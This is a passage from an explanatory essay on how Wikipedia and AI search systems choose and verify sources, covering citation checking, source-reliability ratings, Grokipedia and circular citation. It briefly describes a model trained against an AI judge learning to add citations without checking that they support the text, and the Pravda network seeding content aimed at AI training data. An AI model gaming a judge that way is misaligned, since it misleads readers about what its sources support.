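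German Wikipedia had already adopted a broad ban in February, with almost two-thirds of voters in favor, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. That ban too makes exceptions for translation and for using AI to find errors or do research.

These decisions strengthen the doubt about transferring the rule. Wikipedia's editors concluded that they could not keep up with AI-written text even with a sourcing rule, public edit histories and a large community enforcing the rule, none of which a company has when it starts adding footnotes to a chatbot.

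### What people found when they checked

WikiProject AI Cleanup began by looking for stock phrases that chatbots overuse. According to 林's summary of an *IEEE Spectrum* interview with Lebleu, by October 2026 the project's volunteers were also examining edit histories and checking whether citations supported the text. A common problem was text that misdescribed a real source.

The project's guide tells volunteers to check a suspicious sentence against its source first. If the source doesn't support the sentence, they look at the first version of the article and at the same editor's other recent additions to see how far the problem extends. A tool called WikiBlame helps them trace who added a passage, and they can take difficult cases to a public noticeboard. Someone reading a chatbot's answer can only check the source, because the answer has no edit history, no other contributions to inspect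 and no noticeboard.

Wiki Education, a non-profit that teaches students and others to edit Wikipedia, carried out a more systematic check, described in its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (January 2026). The organisation brings in about 19% of new active editors on the English site. Staff ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram, which detects AI-written text. Pangram flagged 178 of them, none from before the launch of ChatGPT. About half the staff then spent a month of summer 2025 comparing the flagged articles with their sources.

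They expected to find many invented references, but only 7% of the flagged articles had any. More than two-thirds failed verification because they cited real, relevant sources that did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem.

Wiki Education did not report the same check on articles that Pangram had passed, so these figures don't show how much worse AI-written text is than a newcomer's own work. They also reflect the chatbots of 2022 to 2025, but the organisation's staff have seen the same fault since. In a September 2026 discussion, its chief technology officer, Sage Ross, said that models could produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that AI "usually completely breaks down" when linking a specific claim to a specific source (Wiki Education, *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI*, 2026).

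The review also shows the limits of open checking. Anyone could read the faulty articles on Wikipedia, some of which had probably been there for years, and most looked acceptable at a glance. When staff proposed deleting several of the worst, other editors withdrew the proposals. The errors were found because an organisation paid people to look for them and had software to narrow the search.

Wiki Education has since moved much of the checking to the participants who used chatbots. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), staff remove flagged text from live articles and ask the participant to confirm each claim by quoting the paragraph it relies on. The text can return only if the participant does this. In autumn 2025, when the organisation began sending warnings and offering training, 5% of participants added flagged text to live articles, compared with the roughly 25% staff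 had expected from the earlier trend.

An AI company could adopt the same requirement and have its system show the supporting paragraph beside each claim. The reader would still have to compare the two, but would not have to search a long document first.

### The cost of checking 100 citations

Suppose a deep research agent writes a report with 100 claims and one citation for each. Raters in earlier studies took about one to ten minutes to check each claim. At five minutes each, checking 100 citations would take 8 hours and 20 minutes. At $35 an hour, that would cost about $290.

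Few readers will spend a working day checking every citation, so most would have to check a random sample. The table shows the chance that a sample includes at least one bad citation, depending on how many bad citations the report contains.

| Citations checked | Time | 1 bad citation in the report | 5 bad citations | 20 bad citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 minutes | 5% | 23% | 68% |
| 10 | 50 minutes | 10% | 42% | 90% |
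| 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 20% | 68% | 99% |
| 50 | 4 hours 10 minutes | 50% | 97% | More than 99.9% |
| 100 | 8 hours 20 minutes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Checking a sample of a report's citations can show that the report is generally unreliable, but it is likely to miss a single serious mistake. If one citation out of 100 is wrong, a reader who checks 20 at random has an 80% chance of missing it.

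Checking a sample of citations doesn't fix a report. If 20 of its 100 citations are bad, a sample of 20 will include about four of them, and the other 16 will remain in the report. The reader can then reject the report or check the rest.

A reader making a decision should usually first check the claims that could change it. If a report on a medicine contains 100 claims but the decision depends on the dose, the main side effect and one interaction, the reader can check those three in 15 minutes. This works only if the reader can tell which claims matter, and the report can still mislead by leaving out a fourth claim that matters.

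On Wikipedia, the same day of work would serve everyone who reads the article. If 10,000 people read it before it changes much, a complete check amounts to three seconds of work per reader. A private report has one reader, who has to do all the work. Companies could recover some of Wikipedia's advantage by saving each verified claim with its source and reusing both when another user asks about the same thing.

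### Machines that do the checking

The obvious reply is that people don't need to do all this, because software can read sources much faster than they can. Petroni and colleagues built an early system for the purpose, SIDE, which they described in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (2023). It works in three steps:

1. It takes a passage from a Wikipedia article and searches a large collection of web pages for others that might support it.
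2. A language model trained on existing Wikipedia citations scores how well the current source and each of the alternatives support the passage.
3. If an alternative scores higher than the current source, SIDE suggests it to an editor, who decides whether to make the change.

For the citations that SIDE rated weakest, people usually preferred its suggestion to the original source. That doesn't prove the original was wrong, since an adequate source can be worse than another. But the ranking can still help editors focus on the citations that most need attention.

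Newer tools check whether a source supports a specific claim. A Wikipedia volunteer has built one to flag citations that don't match the text, although Lebleu says it still makes mistakes, according to 林. Researchers' own AI judges also make mistakes. Those used by Hirsch and colleagues and in *DeepTRACE* agreed with people roughly four times in five.

A checker with that sort of accuracy can still save a lot of work. Suppose it correctly classifies 80% of good citations and 80% of bad ones, and a report has 20 bad citations out of 100. It will flag 16 of the bad ones and mistakenly flag 16 good ones. At five minutes each, a person who checks the 32 flagged citations will find 16 errors in 2 hours and 40 minutes. If they checked 32 citations at random instead, they would find only six or seven in the same time.

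If the company deletes all the flagged claims without checking them, the report keeps 68 claims, four of which have bad citations. The share of good citations rises from 80% to about 94%, but the reader loses 16 well-supported claims.

The same checker becomes less useful as AI systems improve. If only two of the 100 citations are bad, it will flag about 21, and on average fewer than two of those will be real errors. Readers who keep finding nothing wrong with flagged citations will probably stop checking them, so a checker has to become more accurate along with the system it checks.

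A checker also has to read the sources. Hou and colleagues had four AI models judge answers that scientists had already judged. The models could see the citations but could not open them. All four favoured answers with a wider spread of sources about three to four times as strongly as the scientists had. Developers often use AI judges of this kind to train new models. A system trained to score well with such a judge could learn to add references throughout its answers without checking that any of them support the text.

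Even a checker that can open web pages will not be able to read every source. About a fifth of the references on English Wikipedia had no link when Piccardi and colleagues studied them, and many links lead to books or journals that require payment. If companies delete whatever their software can't confirm, they will strengthen the preference for free websites that Wunsch noticed in chatbots.

Mistakes can also go unnoticed if the checker shares the weaknesses of the system it checks, as may have happened when GPT-5 judged its own answers for *DeepTRACE*. A model that misreads a table while writing an answer may misread it again while checking. Companies could reduce this risk by having a different developer's model do the checking, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes.

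People would therefore still have to check the checkers, but one group could do this for everyone who uses them. Comparing 1,000 of a checker's verdicts with the sources, at five minutes each, would take about 83 hours. The resulting error rates would apply to every user's reports on similar subjects until the company changed the checker or the system that writes the reports.

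## Who decides which sources are reliable

A person or program can check whether a source supports a claim, but somebody also has to decide whether the source is good enough to cite. Suppose a newspaper gives 2 May as a footbridge's opening date and a local historian's blog gives 9 May. If editors accept only one of these sources, the article will give that source's date, and they can make that choice without discussing the bridge itself.

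A rule about sources leads people to argue about sources instead of individual claims. This saves work, because one decision about a newspaper applies to everything it prints. It also makes each decision matter more, because anyone who gets a newspaper accepted or excluded can affect thousands of articles without disputing any statement in them.

### Wikipedia's list of rated sources

English Wikipedia's editors kept having the same arguments about whether certain publications were reliable. Since 2018 they have summarised the results on a page called *Reliable sources/Perennial sources*, usually known as the perennial sources list, which has five main ratings.

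| Rating | What it means for an editor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Normally acceptable within its areas of expertise | Agence France-Presse |
| No consensus, or depends on context | Judge each use separately | AllSides, which rates media bias |
| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid, and never use for information about a living person | AlterNet, a left-wing news site |
| Deprecated | Generally prohibited, and software may warn editors who try to cite it | *Daily Mail* |
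| Blacklisted | Software blocks links to it unless editors grant an exception | City-Data, part of a group of sites that republish other people's content |

Editors normally add a source to the list after two significant discussions of its reliability, or after one request for comment (a formal discussion that ends with a written statement of the outcome). A discussion on the reliable sources noticeboard can count as significant if the heading names the source and as few as two editors comment on the source's reliability.

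Other ratings involve far more people. In 2024 about 120 editors spent two months discussing the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. They rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but still generally reliable on hate groups and extremism in the United States.

Any editor can reopen a rating by bringing new evidence or a new argument to the noticeboard. But only a newer request for comment can overturn an earlier one that is still current. Editors may also treat repeated challenges to a recent decision as disruptive. Wikipedia's new page patrol source guide warns that challenges to sources on the list are much less likely to succeed than those to a rating based on a single discussion.

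Wikipedia editors sometimes change a source's rating. In 2010 they judged Fox News biased but generally reliable. They later lowered its rating for politics and science in stages, and by June 2024 they considered it generally unreliable on both subjects.

A source with a good rating is not reliable for every use. A news organisation that is reliable on politics may be a poor source on philosophy, and its opinion columns are only as reliable as their authors. Editors may also cite even a deprecated newspaper for an uncontroversial fact about itself. If a source is missing from the list, editors haven't argued about it repeatedly, which may be because it is obviously good or obviously bad.

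In practice, the lowest ratings come close to a ban. According to Wikipedia's deprecated sources page, software may automatically undo an edit that cites a deprecated source if the editor is not logged in. After editors deprecate or blacklist a source, the median lifespan of a citation to it falls by more than two-thirds.

### The political dispute over the ratings

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia with Wales and later became a prominent critic of it, wants editors to abandon the list. In *Nine Theses* (2025), he argues that it favours the left. Editors rate CNN, MSNBC and *Mother Jones* generally reliable, but they rate the *New York Post* generally unreliable and deprecate Breitbart and *The Epoch Times*. Sanger also objects to low ratings for some Christian, Jewish and Hindu sources.

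Sanger thinks the ratings keep true or plausible stories out of Wikipedia until established newspapers accept them. His examples include reports about a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter and the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory.

Sanger also argues more generally that the neutrality policy covers only views found in reliable sources, so if the source ratings favour one side, even an editor who summarises the permitted sources fairly will favour it. He would let editors cite many more sources, attribute controversial claims to whoever made them, and tell readers how different groups regard each source. He would also allow competing articles on the same subject, each with a declared perspective and its own rules for sources.

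Renée DiResta, a researcher who studies online propaganda, defends the present system. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, she points out that anyone can read Wikipedia's rules, join the discussions and change an article by providing good citations. In her view, the critics have turned to criticizing the rules because reputable sources keep contradicting particular claims, for example that vaccines cause autism or that the 2020 American election was stolen.

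Some Republican politicians complain that Wikipedia's editors unfairly exclude outlets such as *The Epoch Times* and The Gateway Pundit. According to DiResta, members of Congress including Ted Cruz, James Comer and Nancy Mace want Wikipedia to identify the volunteers who arbitrate its disputes and have tried to overturn its rules on sources. She is not a neutral witness, because testimony in Congress had falsely accused her research team of censoring 22 million tweets.

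Sanger's examples show a real drawback. Waiting for established sources means being late whenever those sources are slow or wrong, as the engineer with the photograph found. But a list of doubted stories that proved true doesn't show that the ratings are mistaken, because it leaves out the doubted stories that proved false. Suppose an outlet publishes 50 stories that the established press doubts, and five prove true. A critic can name five scandals that Wikipedia ignored, but an editor who ignored all 50 stories would have been right about 45 of them.

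DiResta's argument also has a gap, because open discussions can still produce lopsided results if one side stops taking part. Sanger believes that most conservatives who worked on political articles have left. He gives no count, but any process that depends on volunteers carries this risk.

Outsiders also have little power over a rating. More than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the ADL decision, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, replied that it does not intervene in such decisions. The ADL's supporters could change the result only by persuading editors.

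### Measuring accuracy and politics separately

Editors also rate left-wing sites such as AlterNet, Daily Kos and Occupy Democrats poorly on the list, so they do not exempt the left. They might still judge left-wing sources more leniently than right-wing ones. To find out, researchers would need to measure sources' accuracy independently of their politics.

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) comes close to doing this for the sources that AI systems cite. The study analysed 366,087 citations from the conversations that Miroyan and colleagues had collected in spring 2025. About 9% were to news outlets. It scored each outlet's political leaning by whether registered Democrats or Republicans had shared it more on Twitter. For quality, it used scores that combined ratings from fact-checkers, researchers and media-rating organisations.

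| Company | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets | High-quality outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

Most of the cited outlets were near the political centre by this measure, but left-leaning ones greatly outnumbered right-leaning ones.

Some of the imbalance comes from the method, which classifies outlets by which Americans share them. The Spanish newspaper *El País*, the French newspaper *Le Monde* and the Russian business site RBC all count as left-leaning on this measure, and together they account for about a quarter of OpenAI's left-leaning citations. The study also has no baseline. If Democrats share most large news sites more than Republicans do, even a random selection of those sites would lean left.

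The quality scores can't settle Sanger's complaint, because he could reply that the raters share the editors' outlook. A better test would be to take random factual claims from outlets across the political spectrum, remove the outlets' names, and have people of different politics check each claim against original documents. If the low-rated outlets made more errors than the others, the ratings would be measuring accuracy. If not, Sanger would have a strong case.

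### Places and subjects with few sources

The ratings also cover only a small part of what people might cite. The perennial sources list included 880 websites when *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) used it, and many of them are large English-language publications. The list offers little help to someone judging a small-town newspaper or a regional history in another language.

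English Wikipedia deprecates several Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets, while Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media. Both choices can cause problems when a country has little independent journalism. An editor who excludes state media may have nothing to cite about a new bridge in an Iranian province, and one who accepts it may repeat the government's account of a protest.

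AI systems sometimes avoid this choice by using foreign sources. Yang summarises a study in which Brantner, Karlsson and Kuai asked Microsoft's Copilot about Taiwan's 2024 presidential election in five languages. Copilot relied mostly on British and American outlets, whatever the language of the question. The outlets' reports may well have been accurate, but journalists wrote them for readers abroad, who want to know different things about an election than voters do.

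### Which sources AI systems choose

Wikipedia's editors publish their ratings of sources and the discussions that led to them. AI companies mostly don't explain how their systems choose sources, so researchers have to infer this from the answers.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the pages that Google's ordinary search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash model returned for 11,500 queries in December 2025. It measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of different pages across both. Two lists of ten pages with three in common contain 17 different pages, so their similarity is 3/17, or about 0.18.

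| Lists compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| AI Overviews and ordinary search | 0.18 |
| Gemini and ordinary search | 0.16 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 |
| Ordinary search, run twice | 0.78 |
| AI Overviews, run twice | 0.66 |
| Gemini, run twice | 0.46 |

The systems differed from one another much more than each differed from itself, so chance explains only part of the disagreement. Ordinary search engines also show low overlap. On 100 queries, Google's ordinary results overlapped even less with Bing's than with the sources used by Google's own AI systems.

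Google's AI Overviews and its ordinary search seem to favour similar websites but pick different pages from them. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared the 100 websites cited most by each of these systems and by ChatGPT's search. Google's two systems had a 68% overlap, while ChatGPT's search had only about 25% in common with either. Wikipedia was the most cited site in all three, so its editors' ratings of sources also affect what users of AI systems read.

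Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews and Gemini relied less on well-known websites than ordinary search did. The first result came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries in ordinary search, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Both AI systems were also less likely to cite government and educational institutions, and more likely to cite sites that Google owns, such as YouTube.

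An obscure site can be an excellent source, so popularity is a poor test of quality. For questions about American politicians, the researchers also used credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which rated 10.6% of all sources in ordinary search as questionable, compared with 11.4% in AI Overviews and 15.0% in Gemini. About half the sources had no rating, so the small gap between ordinary search and AI Overviews is hard to interpret.

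Someone searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua before it had taken place, and the AI Overview answered that Paul had won. It cited several pages, but the claim appeared in only one, a Facebook post by a satirical sports account. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) lists sites on which a detector classified every cited page as AI-generated, including one with 62 such pages. Such detectors make mistakes, but they are unlikely to be wrong about a whole site.

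Publishers influence the selection too. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including the *New York Times*, the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, all of which had blocked Google from using their pages for this purpose. A Wikipedia editor can cite a newspaper without its owners' permission, but an AI system that respects such blocks loses some of the sources most likely to have checked their facts.

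Outsiders also struggle to find out which sources a system tends to cite. *Sources of Truth* (2026) asked AI systems about mental health. In English, ChatGPT cited 641 different websites. GPT-5.4 mini, a model that OpenAI offers to software developers, cited 21, partly because it searched the web for only half of the questions. An auditor who tested GPT-5.4 mini to save money would learn little about what ChatGPT's users see.

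Even one product can cite different sources for the same question from one minute to the next. *Ask Again* (2026) repeatedly asked ChatGPT questions that it answers with a ranked list. When ChatGPT had run the same search for two answers, they cited different sets of websites about 64% of the time. The lists were nearly as similar when the websites differed (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical) as when they matched (0.82). A reader who objects to a cited site may therefore ask again and find that the site is gone but the answer has hardly changed.

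### Attempts to get cited

People can try to influence AI systems' answers by supplying the sources. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes the training of a language model for European languages, summarises investigations that concluded the network mainly targeted AI training data rather than human readers.

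Estimates of its success differ widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. For a later study in Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions about pro-Kremlin narratives. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites (UTS, 2025).

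The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard asked about specific falsehoods that the network had spread. If hardly anyone else has written about a claim, a search will return mostly the network's own pages. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, calls this lack of other sources a "data void". The network may therefore have little effect on answers to common questions and much more on answers to obscure ones, although 13 questions are too few to be confident of that.

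The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), the think tank where Maristany de las Casas works, asked four chatbots more than 300 questions about the war in Ukraine, in five languages. *AI chatbots are spewing Russian propaganda, study finds* (Desmarais, 2025) reports that almost one in five answers linked to Russian state sources, and that these links were more common when the question was worded in a biased or malicious way. Counting links to state sources is a different measure from NewsGuard's. A chatbot that cites a Russian state outlet for what the Russian government announced may be using an appropriate source, as Wikipedia's editors may be when they cite a deprecated outlet for information about itself.

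Companies also pay marketers to get their websites into AI answers, a service known as generative engine optimisation. Grossman and colleagues doubt that it is reliable. AI Overviews and Gemini share so few sources that success with one may not carry over to the other, and a page that appears in one answer may be missing from the next. But marketers may not need to control each answer, because a company that appears in 30% of answers instead of 10% has tripled its exposure, even if nobody can predict which answers will include it.

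### Grokipedia's sources

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its Grok language model. Musk had accused Wikipedia of political bias and promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". Readers can suggest corrections, but they can't edit the articles or vote on which sources Grok should use.

Triedman and Mantzarlis collected almost all of Grokipedia's 885,279 original articles and compared them with the Wikipedia articles with the same titles. More than half carried a notice that xAI had adapted them from Wikipedia. Grokipedia's articles had about twice as many citations, but fewer of them were to well-rated sources.

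| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites with high outside quality scores | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows use Wikipedia's own ratings. This favors Wikipedia because its editors try to follow those ratings and its software blocks most blacklisted links. The last row uses the same kind of outside scores as Yang's study, and the results differ in the same direction.

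The ninefold difference in the third row exaggerates the gap, because an article with twice as many citations has twice as many chances to include a bad one. The share of Grokipedia's citations that went to blacklisted sites was a little under four times Wikipedia's. Out of roughly 40 million citations, Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times. Wikipedia cited neither. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for a branch of the Wikimedia organisation, though the two researchers have published their data for others to check.

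The difference was greatest on controversial subjects. Of 2,056 Grokipedia articles on these subjects, 85.5% cited a generally unreliable source and 21.7% cited a blacklisted one. Mantzarlis's preliminary figures for Wikipedia, which DiResta quotes, were 53% and 2%.

Some of Grokipedia's sources would not count as published evidence under any of Wikipedia's ratings. Its article on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt supported a sentence about a food contamination scandal by linking to a conversation in which someone had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to conversations with Grok in Grokipedia's articles.

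A more recent comparison, *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, revised October 2026), classifies by type the sources cited in 1,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles and in Grokipedia's versions as of September 2026. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. Academic sources made up about 27% and 10%, respectively. Grokipedia's share of user-generated content, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was nearly five times Wikipedia's.

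This seems to contradict Triedman and Mantzarlis, who found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most cited and only two among Wikipedia's. But many Wikipedia citations are to scholarly books, often through a link to Google Books or the Internet Archive. Triedman and Mantzarlis classified the website, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified the book. Classifying the book is better for this purpose, because a reader who follows the link is relying on the book.

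Mehdizadeh and colleagues rightly warn against treating the types as a ranking of quality. A government census, for example, is a better source for a town's population than a newspaper. But under Wikipedia's rule, sources should have a reputation for checking facts, and few personal blogs or social media accounts do, so Grokipedia's selection is weaker by that standard.

### Who can contest a decision

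No method of choosing sources will satisfy everyone, so it matters what people can do when they think a choice is wrong.

| Method | Who decides | What someone who disagrees can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | A government or rating organisation | Ask that body to change the list, or go to court if the law allows it |
| Community process | Volunteers who join the discussion | Present evidence in public and start a new discussion later |
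| Developer choice | The company that runs the system | Send feedback, which the company can ignore |
| User choice | Each reader | Change the settings or use another system |

A fixed list is predictable and easy to inspect. *TildeOpen LLM* describes a model whose training data excluded websites under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network, and sites on lists of known disinformation sources. The policy is published, so critics can at least see what to object to. A company could filter citations in the same way. The main weakness of a fixed list is that it treats everything on a website alike, whereas Wikipedia's editors can trust the ADL on one subject and not on another. A fixed list also gives governments a way to exclude their critics.

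A community process lets people see who argued for a decision and why, but it is slow and favours those with time to spare. It also depends on a community, which AI companies do not have. A company could still start from Wikipedia's published ratings and correct them where it had better evidence.

Developers can act much faster, but a person affected by an error has to rely on the developers' goodwill. Grokipedia's first entry on DiResta repeated the false claim about the 22 million tweets. She reported it, and the entry changed about two weeks later. DiResta points out that on Wikipedia she could have presented her evidence to human editors and appealed if they rejected it. Two weeks is not especially slow, since mistakes on Wikipedia can last for years, but she had no way to learn whether anybody was considering her complaint.

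Letting users choose would avoid imposing one group's ratings on everyone, and Sanger's competing articles would work similarly. Truth Social, the social network Donald Trump founded, already has an AI search tool with a narrow range of sources. In several hours of testing, DiResta found that it cited almost nothing but conservative outlets such as Fox News and *The Epoch Times*. It still answered that the 2020 election was not stolen, because the Fox articles it cited acknowledged this. But a reader who used only this tool would rarely learn what other outlets had reported.

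Users also seem unlikely to push companies towards better sources. Yang examined 1,534 votes between pairs of AI answers that both cited news, and found that neither the quality of the outlets nor their politics had a significant effect on which answer people preferred. And when a person switches to another system, the first one's errors remain for everyone else, including anyone it makes false statements about.

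The most defensible arrangement for an AI system combines these methods. The company would publish which sources its system excludes or favours, with reasons, and keep a public record of changes. Anyone could challenge an entry with evidence, such as a record of uncorrected errors, and people outside the company would decide the appeal. Users could narrow or widen the selection. The company would still control the system, but it could no longer change its sources unnoticed. The people who hear appeals could come under political pressure, as Evans and colleagues feared for their evaluators of truth. But publishing the evidence behind a rating would make a mistaken one easier to reverse.

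Companies could also describe a source instead of excluding it. In ISD's *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda*, Maristany de las Casas suggests that chatbots could explain why a Russian outlet is under sanctions. Sanger makes a similar proposal for opposite reasons. He wants Wikipedia to cite more of the sources it now rejects and tell readers how different groups regard them. The description would have to be in the text of the answer, because few readers open a citation. A short phrase such as "according to the Russian state news agency" lets people discount the claim without clicking.

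## When sources copy one another

People usually rate sources one at a time, and good ratings for two newspapers don't show whether one copied the other. In circular citation, a claim seems to be supported by several sources, but they trace back to one another. Each citation may be real, reputable and accurate about what the source contains, so someone who checks them one by one will find nothing wrong.

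### The Brazilian aardvark

The coati is a raccoon relative that lives in the Americas. In July 2008 a 17-year-old student added to its Wikipedia article that people also called it the "Brazilian aardvark". He gave no source because he had made the name up as a private joke. He and his brother had mistaken coatis at the Iguaçu Falls for aardvarks, which live in Africa.

For nearly two years, any editor could have removed the name because it had no source. Meanwhile, hundreds of websites repeated it. On 21 June 2010 the *Independent*, the *Daily Express* and *Metro* used it in articles about exotic animals living wild in Britain. The Wikipedia article eventually cited a newspaper article as proof of the name.

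According to The Signpost (2024), a newspaper that Wikipedia's editors write for one another, the name also appeared in the *Daily Telegraph* and in works published by the universities of Chicago and Cambridge. It stayed on Wikipedia until May 2014, when the *New Yorker* exposed the joke.

Three of the newspapers ran the story on the same day, so they probably worked from the same announcement rather than copying Wikipedia separately. In that case, a reader who found all three would have been relying on one careless writer for the name.

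A nickname is a slightly unfair example, because a name becomes correct if enough people use it, whereas the opening date of a footbridge stays the same even if many newspapers misprint it.

### Why Wikipedia's defence fails

Wikipedia's verifiability policy bans citing Wikipedia, websites that mirror it, and publications that rely on it, to prevent circular sourcing. The only exception is for articles that discuss Wikipedia itself.

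This works when the copying is visible. A mirror site reproduces whole articles, so an editor can recognise it by comparing the text. Comparing the text doesn't help when a journalist borrows only two words. The *Independent* listed the coati as "also known as the Brazilian aardvark" and placed it in Cumbria, and an editor could not tell from this that the name came from Wikipedia.

Once the name had a citation, anyone who wanted to remove it had to point to a specific problem, and the idea that the reporter may have looked at Wikipedia was only a guess. Exceptional claims require several high-quality sources, but that stricter rule wouldn't have helped either, because a nickname is hardly exceptional and several national newspapers had printed it by the summer of 2010.

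### A story about spinach

Scholars also copy one another. A note to Wikipedia's rule on mirrors cites a paper on this, Ole Bjørn Rekdal's "Academic urban legends" (2014). Rekdal retells the paper's main example in the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees' *Shades of grey in academic citation practice* (2016).

Rekdal had read that spinach owed its reputation for iron to a misplaced decimal point, which made its iron content look ten times too high. He read this in a 1995 medical article by K. Sune Larsson about how inadequate citation spreads false data. Larsson cited a 1981 article by T. Hamblin in the *British Medical Journal*. When Rekdal looked it up, he found that Larsson had misreported it in several ways, and that Hamblin gave no reference, name or date for the decimal error. Rekdal found no documentation that the error had ever happened.

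Many other journal articles and books had repeated the story. Rekdal points out that a writer could cite a long list of them for the claim, all from respected publishers, and each would lead back to the same undocumented sentence by Hamblin. He calls this a confidence trick. Yet the list would score 100% for citation precision, because every source on it contains the claim.

The names of the German scientists who supposedly discovered the error change from one version of the story to the next, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2014), a blog about academic publishing. The criminologist Mike Sutton, who traced it in 2010, also found that Popeye's creator had recommended spinach for its vitamin A.

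The lesson people draw from the story happens to be correct. Spinach does not have much more iron than other green vegetables, and it contains substances that make the iron harder for the body to absorb. A reader who confirmed this in a nutrition textbook might then believe the tale about the decimal point as well.

Publishing a correction doesn't always stop sources from repeating an error. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (Letrud and Hernes, 2019) examined 613 articles that cited one of three critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the supposed tendency of people to behave differently when they know someone is observing them. Of these articles, 468 treated the effect as real, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it. In 404 cases, the article cited the critique as if it supported the effect, presumably because the writers had not read the critique or had misunderstood it.

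Letrud and Hernes acknowledge that the critiques may have persuaded many readers who then stopped mentioning the effect and so weren't counted. But an AI system that judged the question by counting these papers would find almost 12 in favour for every one against.

### How much a copied source is worth

Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a decent source would print the claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Finding the claim in such a source multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4. After *n* independent sources, the odds are

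¼ × 4^*n*

With one source, the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. With two, they are 4 to 1, or 80%, and with three, they are 16 to 1, or about 94%.

If the second and third sources copied the first without checking, they would have printed the claim whether it was true or false, so they leave the odds unchanged. The reader should still be 50% confident in the claim, but a reader who thinks the three sources are independent will be 94% confident.

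Often a reader can't tell whether a source copied. If there is a chance *c* that a later source simply repeated the first one, and otherwise it checked as usual, finding the claim there multiplies the odds by

(*c* + 0.8(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*))

| Chance that each later source copied the first | Each later source multiplies the odds by | Belief after three sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 94% |
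| 50% | 1.5 | 69% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 53% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

Even a moderate chance of copying removes much of the benefit of extra sources. If the chance is 90%, a reader would need about 44 later sources, instead of two, to reach 94%. A long list of references may therefore be weaker evidence than two sources that could not have been copied from each other, such as the diary of someone who crossed the bridge on its first day and the council's minutes.

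### Chatbots that cite an AI-written encyclopedia

A language model can restate a claim in different words on thousands of pages, so that nobody can recognise the copies by their wording. Memon and West (2024) warned in *Search engines post-ChatGPT* that search engines would start to index AI-generated text and then answer questions from it. Google was already indexing answers from Poe, a chatbot service run by Quora.

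By January 2026, chatbots were citing Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. Heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that the *Guardian* found ChatGPT citing it in tests with GPT-5.2, and that Grokipedia's content had also appeared in answers from Claude. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also names Google's Gemini. The entry's summary is labelled "AI generated", which makes it a poor second source. These reports establish that chatbots cite Grokipedia, but not how often.

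According to Herter (2026), *Elon Musk's Grokipedia used as source in ChatGPT answers*, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT's web search draws on a broad range of public sources and viewpoints, shows its sources for transparency, and has programmes to filter out sources with low credibility. The point about transparency is fair, because a reader who sees Grokipedia's name can discount the claim. But the reader can't do this if the source shown is a blog that took the claim from Grokipedia.

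Citing Grokipedia beside Wikipedia can also make one source look like two, since xAI adapted many of Grokipedia's articles from Wikipedia. If Grokipedia takes an unsupported claim from a conversation with Grok and ChatGPT then repeats it, ChatGPT's citation shows the reader that the claim came from Grokipedia, but not that Grokipedia got it from a chatbot.

### The invented disease

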